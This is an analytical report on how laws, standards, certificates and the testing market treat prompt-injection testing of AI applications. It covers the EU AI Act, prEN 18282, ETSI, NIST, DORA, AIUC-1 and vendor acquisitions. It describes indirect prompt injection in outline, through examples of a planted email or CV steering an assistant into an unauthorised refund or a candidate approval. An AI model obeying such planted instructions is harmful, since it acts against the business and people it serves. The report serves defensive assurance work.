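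Most providers of systems listed in Annex III, including recruitment software, will assess their own compliance. Outside assessment is mainly for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition. A regulator could still ask to see a recruitment provider's test results, and a violation could bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But unlike the payment-card rule, the AI Act does not require the provider's testers to be independent of its development team.

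Article 55 is more explicit about the kind of testing. Since 2 August 2025, it has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing. The duty concerns the model and what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public or the economy. The supplier of the shop's model could meet it without checking whether a customer's email can trigger a refund.

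### A later start date

The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in the products covered by Annex I now apply from 2 August 2028.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. That will depend largely on whether switching to a different language model counts as a significant change. It should count as one for security reasons, because the provider's earlier test results may no longer hold. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does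 not change.

The lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. Harmonised standards are European standards written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that does not follow the standard must prove compliance another way.

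According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then announced that, as an exception, they can skip the final vote on a draft if its public consultation goes well, and leave the comments for the next version. This may be the only way to have standards ready in time, but the first edition could still contain an unclear testing requirement that someone pointed out during the consultation.

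By late October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The cybersecurity standard was still in development.

### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is the draft standard meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It went out for consultation in May 2026, and the German round ended on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards body.

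The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act leaves out. These definitions are useful because the draft defines an adversarial example narrowly, as a small change to a normal input, such as noise added to a picture. That poorly fits an instruction for a model to approve a candidate.

The draft's category of data poisoning, however, is broader than the Act's. The Act refers to attacks on training data, while the draft also includes data that a system retrieves during use. If an attacker planted text in one of the shop's old support tickets, a tester could record it as indirect prompt injection or as data poisoning.

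One clause of the draft covers verification and testing. Its headings include the points in a system's life that trigger a test, the choice of relevant attacks, test design, assumptions about what the attacker knows, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. The published test guides mostly leave acceptance criteria to the company. The draft's section on them shares a single page with parts of several other sections, so it can hardly set success-rate limits for each kind of attack.

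Where a technique in the standard is not reasonably attainable, providers may also use an alternative and justify it in their technical documentation. This is sensible in a field where methods change every few months, and it would suit a provider that rents its model and can't inspect it. A provider could also use this option to avoid an expensive test, and a regulator would then have to judge whether the justification was adequate.

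The draft deals only with weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards. A provider that followed only this draft might test whether a CV can manipulate the model but never check who can open the database of candidates.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that after a standard is published, the Commission will review it against the Act and submit it for listing in the Official Journal only if it reflects the law accurately. Until prEN 18282 is listed, conforming to it gives a provider no legal advantage. But the draft is already a reasonable guide to what a regulator may expect. It can apply to systems outside the high-risk category, so the shop could use it voluntarily.

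### ETSI's baseline and the UK code

Another European standard is already finished. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) comes from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which first published it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. The European standard, EN 304 223, followed in December. It covers AI systems in general, with no high-risk category, and contains these provisions on testing:

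- Developers *shall* ensure that every model, application and system they release has undergone testing as part of a security assessment.
- The organisation that deploys a system *shall* test it first, with the developer's support.
- Both *shall* rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use.
- Both *should* use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems.
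- Developers *should* treat a major update as a new version and test it again.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The shop could therefore have its own developers test the assistant and still conform. It would have to run some evaluations itself, so it could not rely entirely on the supplier's system card.

ETSI (2026) mentioned indirect prompt injection when it announced the standard in January, but the standard itself uses the term only in the introduction. The provision on threat modelling gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as examples, the last two being ways of extracting information about a model's training data. A tester could still argue that the standard covers prompt injection, since it requires developers and operators to design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as attempts to manipulate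 a model with specially crafted inputs.

"Withstand" can't mean complete resistance if no known defence provides it. A more realistic provision requires developers who find a threat they can't resolve to inform the organisation that deploys the system, which must then inform its users. That is a good rule for unresolved prompt-injection findings. In the shop's case, staff who approve refunds would be told that an email can mislead the assistant.

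The standard sets no number of attempts, acceptable success rate or interval between tests, so a shop that tried three planted emails could say it had tested the assistant. ETSI was developing a companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

Companies don't have to follow the European standard unless a law or contract requires it. National standards bodies, however, had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. It is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so conforming to it creates no presumption that a CV-screening system complies with Article 15.

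ETSI based its standard on a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. The testing principle is nearly the same in both, and techUK reported that the government planned to update its code to match the standard. Publication alone seems to have had a limited effect. In the government's business survey later that year, most of the businesses using or considering AI still had no security practices for it.

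### NIST's guidance

American guidance names prompt injection more directly. In July 2024 NIST published a *Generative AI Profile* to accompany its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile describes direct and indirect prompt injection and suggests red teaming to assess how well a system resists such attacks. A separate NIST report on attacks on machine learning, updated in March 2025, gives testers and buyers common terms for the two forms.

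Both documents are voluntary. A company can say it follows NIST's framework without taking that particular action, because organisations choose the actions that suit their risks. The shop should therefore ask a supplier which actions it took and request the results.

NIST has also begun work that could lead to firmer requirements. US federal agencies must use its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and they select controls according to how much harm a system's failure would cause. Penetration testing is among the controls for systems whose failure would be most harmful. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI through sets of controls called overlays, with separate ones for language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. If an overlay linked the penetration-testing control to prompt injection, agencies that had to use that overlay would need to test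 for the attack, and would probably require their suppliers to do the same.

In January 2026, the NIST centre behind the agent-hijacking experiment also asked the public for advice on securing agents. The request may lead to better guidance, but it does not require testing.

### Banks, government buyers and Singapore

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, gives financial firms testing duties similar to those in the payment-card rule. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test every computer system and application that supports a critical or important function. The testers may be employees but must be independent, and the firm must have procedures for fixing the problems they find. Regulators also select some firms for a more demanding test, held at least every three years, in which testers imitate a real attacker on live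 systems.

DORA contains no exception for AI. If a bank used a language model to help approve payments, the application would probably support a critical function and need a yearly test. But the law lists penetration testing as one of many possible methods, alongside source-code reviews and questionnaires, and doesn't mention prompt injection. So the bank could meet the yearly requirement with a good test of just the software around the model. A supervisor could reasonably ask why nobody had attacked the model, but might not know enough about the risk to do so.

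New York's cybersecurity rules require financial companies to have a qualified person conduct a penetration test from inside and outside their systems at least once a year. The state's regulator issued guidance on AI risks in October 2024 but said it added no new requirements. A financial company that runs a customer chatbot must therefore have its systems tested, but the rules don't explicitly require the tester to try to make the chatbot follow planted instructions.

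An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, required US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment and gave them a year to put this and other minimum practices in place. The category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect how the system is likely to perform in practice, a requirement broader than security. A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, calls for contract terms that let an agency keep monitoring and evaluating a supplier's system. An agency could use those terms to demand a prompt-injection test, but neither memorandum makes that test a general condition of sale.

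Singapore's IMDA has a *Starter Kit* for companies that build language-model applications, and it includes resistance to adversarial prompts among the things to test. The kit gives developers more detail on how to test than DORA does but, unlike DORA, it is voluntary.

### What SOC 2 and the ISO certificates cover

Most companies that buy software get security assurance from a certificate or an auditor's report, not from a statute. A large customer may refuse to sign a contract until the supplier provides such a document. Buyers of AI applications are most likely to see SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and a supplier can obtain any of these without a prompt-injection test.

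**SOC 2** is an American type of audit report. The supplier describes a system and its controls, and an accountant judges those controls against criteria for security and, if the supplier chooses, for privacy and other topics. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The criteria require the supplier to evaluate its controls, and the accompanying notes, which are not requirements, list penetration testing as one way to do so. A supplier might order a yearly test of its website and show the auditor the report, and the auditor could confirm that the control worked even if the test did not cover the AI assistant.

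**ISO/IEC 27001** certifies an organisation's information security management system, which is how it identifies security risks, decides what to do about them and checks that it has done it. One of the 93 controls in the 2022 edition's annex requires the organisation to define and carry out security testing during development, but doesn't specify which attacks to test. The organisation may also accept a risk instead of reducing it, if the person responsible for the risk approves. The shop could record that an email might trigger an undeserved refund of up to £50, accept the possible loss and keep its certificate.

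**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. Its scope includes responsibility for AI systems, their effects on people and the quality of their data. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate an AI system, and by what criteria. A company could satisfy this by checking its assistant for accuracy and bias, without testing it against attacks. This standard's name is the most likely to mislead buyers, because an "AI certificate" sounds like proof that the AI was tested, but it covers the management system around the AI.

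A general clause in any of these three schemes can lead to a specific test for prompt injection. All three begin with the organisation's own risks, and an auditor can question an assessment that leaves out an obvious one. If a shop's assistant reads emails from strangers and issues refunds, an auditor who understands agents should ask how the shop knows that an email can't trigger a payment. "We test for it every quarter" would be a strong answer, and the auditor could then demand the test reports. The schemes therefore don't need a new edition for each new attack.

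A good auditor can ask whether a supplier has tested its AI assistant, but a buyer can't tell from a certificate whether the auditor asked. Two suppliers may hold identical ISO/IEC 27001 certificates even though only one has ever tested its assistant. For more detail, the buyer can ask for the ISO/IEC 27001 statement of applicability, which lists the controls the supplier uses and explains any it has left out. A Type 2 SOC 2 report is more informative because it describes the auditor's checks and their results. If none of those checks mentions the AI assistant, the buyer should assume that the auditor did not examine it.

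A simpler solution is to require the test in the contract. A useful clause would name the application, require tests of both direct and indirect injection, set a minimum number of attempts, and require a new test when the supplier changes the model or adds a tool. It would also entitle the buyer to the findings, including unresolved ones. A clause requiring just "an annual penetration test" would leave the same gap as the general rules. Big customers can insist on the more specific terms, but a small shop buying a standard product probably can't.

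### Comparison with the payment-card rule

The table sorts the instruments by how binding they are. "Contractual" means a company has to comply only because a customer or business partner demands it.

| Instrument | Force | Who has to comply | Date | Testing | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Binding | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Before sale or use, against thresholds the provider sets | Not named |
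| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 | Adversarial testing of the model | Not named |
| DORA | Binding | EU financial firms | Since 17 January 2025 | Yearly, for systems behind critical or important functions | Not named |
| New York financial rules | Binding | Financial companies the state regulates | In force | Yearly penetration test | Not named |
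| M-25-21 | Binding | US federal agencies | Issued April 2025, with a year to comply | Before deployment of high-impact AI | Not named |
| prEN 18282 | Voluntary | Nobody | Draft, May 2026 | Adversarial and red-team testing | Defined, in both forms |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | December 2025 | Before release and before deployment | In the introduction |
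| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Nobody | January 2025 | Much the same as ETSI's | In the introduction |
| NIST *Generative AI Profile* | Voluntary | Nobody | July 2024 | Red teaming, as a suggested action | Named |
| IMDA *Starter Kit* | Voluntary | Nobody | In use | Tests of applications | Under adversarial prompts |
| SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 | Contractual | Suppliers whose customers ask for them | In use | Depends on the supplier's risks and controls | Not named |
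| PCI DSS, Requirement 11.4 | Contractual | Organisations that handle card data | In force | Yearly and after significant changes, with a repeat test after repairs | Not named, but SQL injection is |

The binding instruments leave out prompt injection, and those that name it are voluntary. The payment-card rule has no such split for SQL injection.

DORA comes closest to the card rule, since it already requires yearly tests, independent testers and follow-up. A financial regulator would only have to state that tests of a language-model application must include prompt injection. The AI Act would need more changes, because even after December 2027 it will let providers of recruitment software choose their own attacks and testers, with no fixed date for the next test.

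Visa's 2004 version of the card rule contained only a general testing requirement, but merchants still had a strong reason to comply, because the payment brands and banks behind the rule controlled their ability to take cards. No comparable group controls AI applications' access to their users. The large model suppliers might come closest, since they could make a test a condition of access to their models, but they would be imposing a cost on their own customers.

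## The market for AI security testing: firms, certificates and qualified testers

Because the main laws don't name prompt injection, firms that test for it depend mostly on customers who choose to order the test. Many of these firms are established security or accounting businesses that have added AI testing to their services. Others are specialists, but larger companies bought or agreed to buy at least seven of them in 2025 and 2026.

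### Who sells what

The online shop could hire four kinds of seller to examine its support assistant, and each would deliver something different.

A penetration-testing firm would attack the assistant for an agreed number of days and report its findings. SRLabs, a security consultancy, also checks how much more access the assistant's account has than it needs, because a successful prompt injection can use all of the account's access.

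A bug bounty platform would invite outside researchers to attack the assistant and would pass on their valid reports. In 2025, more than 1,100 customer programmes on HackerOne let researchers attack AI systems in this way.

A maker of testing software would sell the shop a tool that attacks the assistant automatically, as often as the shop likes. An audit firm would check the shop's controls against a published standard and might not attack the assistant.

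Schellman, an established accounting firm that issues SOC reports, ISO certificates and payment-card assessments, now also offers AI red teaming.

An established firm can be a good choice for checking permissions and access control, but it might sell its ordinary web test under a new name and never send the assistant an email containing planted instructions.

### Purchases of specialist companies

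Check Point (2025), Zscaler (2025) and OpenAI (2026) each used their website to announce the purchase of a specialist firm. F5, which sells software for running and securing applications, announced another such purchase in a press release.

| Buyer | Specialist | Announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | CalypsoAI | 11 September 2025 | $180 million in cash |
| Check Point | Lakera | 16 September 2025 | Undisclosed, estimated at $300 million |
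| Zscaler | SPLX | 3 November 2025 | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | 9 March 2026 | Undisclosed |

The CalypsoAI price comes from SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). The Lakera figure is less certain because Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* gives it as fact in the headline but as an estimate in the article. CRN's *Zscaler Acquires SPLX To Boost AI Security, Governance* confirms that the companies didn't disclose the terms of the SPLX deal.

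The only figures for Promptfoo are conflicting valuations from before the sale, not the price OpenAI agreed to pay. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives $86 million, while Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) gives $119 million. Both cite PitchBook, a database of private companies.

Ynetnews also reports that Cato Networks bought Aim, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Tenable bought Apex. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* describes a rush by larger security firms to add AI security to their products.

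The specialist firms were valuable but small. F5 bought CalypsoAI for more than four times what the firm had raised from investors, but the price was less than a quarter of F5's revenue for the previous three months.

The buyers wanted testing as part of a larger product. Zscaler said it would add SPLX's automated red teaming to its security platform, along with software that finds a customer's AI systems and helps govern them. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for building and running agents. This could make testing more common, because a developer who already uses Frontier may not have to find and pay a separate supplier.

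The purchases also leave fewer companies that sell only testing software. OpenAI will own a tool that companies can use to test models, including OpenAI's, so a customer choosing between OpenAI and a competitor should want results from someone else. Penetration-testing firms, bug bounty hunters and government institutes can still provide them. The purchases have narrowed the choice of independent software more than that of independent testers.

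### When the tester also sells the protection

Some specialist firms had a conflict of interest even before they were acquired, because they sold both security tests and the defenses a customer might buy after a poor result. SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* reports that SPLX sold automated red teaming and guardrails, which are filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model. CalypsoAI also sold both. Its tests used more than 10,000 new attack prompts each month to produce a risk score, according to Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition*.

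A company that sells both security tests and filters has a reason to report many successful attacks before the customer buys a filter, and few afterwards. It could do this without falsifying anything. Suppose its first test of the shop's assistant uses attachments and long email threads, and succeeds in 12% of attempts. The shop buys the filter, and the company retests with the prompts it used to develop that filter, of which only 0.5% succeed. The two figures don't measure how much the filter helped, because the attacks changed too. An outside tester who adapted attacks to the filter might still succeed 10% of the time.

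A single risk score makes this hard to notice, and the shop can't tell from it whether any of the 10,000 prompts tried to trigger a refund.

Combining the two services lets the company turn a new attack into a filter rule quickly and gives the shop only one supplier to deal with. Independent penetration testers also have a milder form of the same conflict of interest, since alarming findings can bring them more work. The shop could buy the filter from the first company and hire another firm for the retest, which would repeat the original attacks and add some designed to get past the filter. The payment-card rule requires penetration testers to be organisationally independent, and by the same principle a filter's maker should not be the only judge of whether it works.

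### What AIUC-1 tests

Suppliers of AI agents can now get a certificate based on an assessment that includes attacks on the agent. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched this certification, AIUC-1, in 2025. Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the framework is presented as a "SOC 2 for AI agents".

AIUC submitted the text of its July 2026 requirements with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a document for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Requirement B001 calls for a testing programme that covers adversarial inputs and prompt injection. The guidance under it asks for:

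- comprehensive adversarial testing at least once a quarter, with prompt-injection assessments among the examples;
- secure records of the test cases, methods and outcomes;
- an owner and a deadline for repairs, according to severity.

Under requirement D004, outside experts must also test, at least every three months, whether the agent's tools can take unauthorised actions or reach restricted information. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, says there are 51 requirements in all and that the tests involve thousands of simulated attacks.

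AIUC-1 mentions prompt injection by name, and it calls for tests four times as often as the payment-card rule does. But companies need an AIUC-1 certificate only if their customers ask for one.

AIUC's response includes a hypothetical case similar to the online shop's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The supplier would show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits and that the system records every tool call. Testers would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplemental control, so a supplier may be able to omit it. Omitting it would be reasonable for refunds if code enforces a low limit, but riskier for an agent that emails customers' data.

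B001 doesn't specify a number of attempts or an acceptable attack success rate, and it doesn't distinguish direct from indirect injection. A buyer still needs the test report to find out whether the testers tried indirect injection, for example by planting instructions in an email.

### Who issues the certificate, and who holds it

Under AIUC-1, accredited audit firms examine the supplier's controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues the certificate. Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. BSI also offers the audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and Sensiba (2026), a US accounting firm, announced its full accreditation in November. All three already had audit or certification businesses.

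The certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Fin is a customer-service agent, so it is the known certificate holder most similar to the shop's assistant. In November, BlackLine said it was the first platform for "agentic financial operations" to be certified (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

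These certificate holders sell software to other companies and have a reason to reassure their customers. A company that builds an assistant for its own use has less reason to pay for a certificate. Even a long list of holders would therefore be little help in estimating how many companies test the applications they build for themselves.

Sensiba explains that an audit starts by defining which product or agent it will cover. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to submit and which tools and data to include. If the shop bought a certified support agent and connected it to its own refund system, the certificate might not cover the most dangerous part. In its response, AIUC likewise says that suppliers' certificates don't by themselves show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

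A certificate can also become outdated when the product changes. If a supplier changes its model the day after a quarterly test, up to three months could pass before AIUC tests the new one. Requirement C002 requires internal tests before deployment only for changes that need formal review or approval, and the supplier documents which changes those are. AIUC recommends to the Financial Stability Board that the affected controls be reassessed when there is a new model, tool or permission. The shop should also follow Zeltser's advice to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

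### Insurance and AIUC's independence

AIUC also sells insurance against losses that AI agents cause. AIUC says the policies cover up to $50 million (Coverager, *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*). The company had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026).

AIUC's head, Rune Kvist, argues that insurers have often made new technology safer. Car insurers, for example, helped create crash-test standards. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," Kvist told Fortune (2025).

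Zeltser doubts that AIUC is independent, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares it to the credit-rating agencies that inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies they rated were paying them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

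That reply has some merit, but only where AIUC insures the agent and bears a meaningful share of the loss. Coverager reports that other insurers back the policies, so AIUC's share could be small. ElevenLabs advertises its certification "with AI Insurance", which suggests that a supplier can hold the certificate without the policy. The crash-test comparison is also imperfect, because many US car insurers jointly fund the institute that runs the insurance industry's best-known tests, whereas AIUC's customers include the suppliers it tests.

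AIUC also helps applicants find and fix gaps before the full audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This help is useful, but AIUC can then be judging repairs it recommended. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC-1, because if AIUC's tests overlooked one kind of attack, every certified agent might have the same weakness.

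Neely expects insurance to discipline companies faster than official frameworks do, because insurers can put a price on jailbreaks and data leaks. Companies would have a strong reason to test their agents if insurers charged less for those with good results. To set such prices, insurers need to know how often hijacked agents cause losses and how large those losses are. Public incident records don't yet include enough prompt-injection cases to estimate either reliably.

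Other insurers are also starting to mention AI explicitly in their policies. In September 2026 CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property insurance, the latest step in a rollout it had announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). However, an intellectual property policy deals with matters such as copyright claims, not with prompt-injection attacks such as a planted email that triggers a refund.

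A partnership with accountants may do more to spread AIUC-1. In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, launched a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). Many business customers already ask for a SOC 2 report, which can leave out the AI assistant. If they began asking for the combined version, their suppliers would need regular adversarial tests too. The joint certification is less than two months old, so there has been little time to see whether they will.

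### The Cloud Security Alliance's scheme

The Cloud Security Alliance runs the STAR Registry, a public list of cloud and AI suppliers with information about their security. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes a two-level scheme for AI. At Level 1, the supplier completes a questionnaire about its controls, with no outside audit. It can add a badge by having software validate the answers.

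Level 2 began on 20 November 2025, with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first holders (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025). At launch, a supplier needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score for its answers (Cloud Security Alliance, *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*). The alliance has since added a route for suppliers that hold ISO/IEC 27001 instead. None of these steps is itself an attack on the supplier's application, so the shop shouldn't treat either level as proof of a prompt-injection test.

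Since June 2026, suppliers in the registry that hold AIUC-1 have also been able to display its mark there. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says the mark signals quarterly red teaming. That makes it more relevant to prompt injection than either level alone. But the alliance contributed to AIUC-1, so its recognition is not independent. ElevenLabs also contributed to the standard and holds a certificate. Standards bodies often rely on people from the industry they cover, but buyers should know when the same organisations write, promote and use a standard.

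### How testers prove their skill

Buyers of web security tests can look for accredited firms and certified individuals. CREST's programme with OWASP covers tests of web applications, so a place in it doesn't show that a firm can test a language model. Web testers can take practical exams, such as OffSec's OSWE or PortSwigger's Burp Suite Certified Practitioner, that require them to break into specially prepared applications.

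Personal certificates for AI security are newer and measure different things. The SecOps Group's Certified AI/ML Pentester is a practical exam. ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management, introduced in 2025, covers AI risk management and is for people who already hold a senior security certificate. It could help the shop choose someone to run its security programme, but it doesn't prove that the holder can find an indirect injection.

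The rules for auditors of AI management systems are more developed. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, says the requirements cover auditors' skills, independence and confidentiality. But these auditors judge how a company manages AI, which requires different skills from attacking an AI assistant to test its security.

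AIUC-1 doesn't fill this gap either. AIUC accredits the auditors without an external accreditation body. The auditors review evidence, while AIUC conducts the attacks. An auditor's accreditation is therefore weak evidence of the skill of the people who test the agent.

Until a qualification is widely recognised, buyers can learn more from a firm's earlier work. The shop could ask for an anonymised report on a similar agent and check whether it covers indirect injection, gives the number of attempts and describes a retest. It should also ask whether the people who wrote that report will do the new test, since a firm can win the contract with its best specialist and then send someone else.

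### Why the size of the market is uncertain

The British government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) gives a rough idea of how many companies are involved. It estimates that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, of which 84, or about one in six, specialised in it.

These figures don't show how many prompt-injection testers there are. AI assurance also includes checks for bias, accuracy and legal compliance, and a firm may offer a service that few customers buy. The later British survey of AI security services focused more closely on security, but it covered only a sample of 50 sellers.

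When commercial forecasts of "AI security" spending combine tests with protective software, the total can grow even if spending on tests falls. Suppose customers spend £90 million on filters and £10 million on tests in one year, then £180 million on filters and £5 million on tests in the next. The combined market has grown by 85%, although spending on tests has halved.

Acquisitions of specialist companies make it harder to separate spending on testing from spending on protection. When Zscaler sells monitoring, filters and automated red teaming in a single subscription, outside analysts have to guess how much of the price is for testing, and some customers may never run the tests.

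Even an accurate figure for spending on tests could mislead readers about how common testing is. If automation cut the price of a test from £20,000 to £2,000 and companies bought five times as many, spending would fall by half. The number of tests would be a more useful measure, especially if it separated human testing from automated scans.

Sellers could publish much better evidence from their own records. Cobalt could report how many different language-model applications it tested each year, how many of those tests included indirect injection, and how many customers returned for another test. AIUC could report the same figures for agents, along with how many failed their first test.
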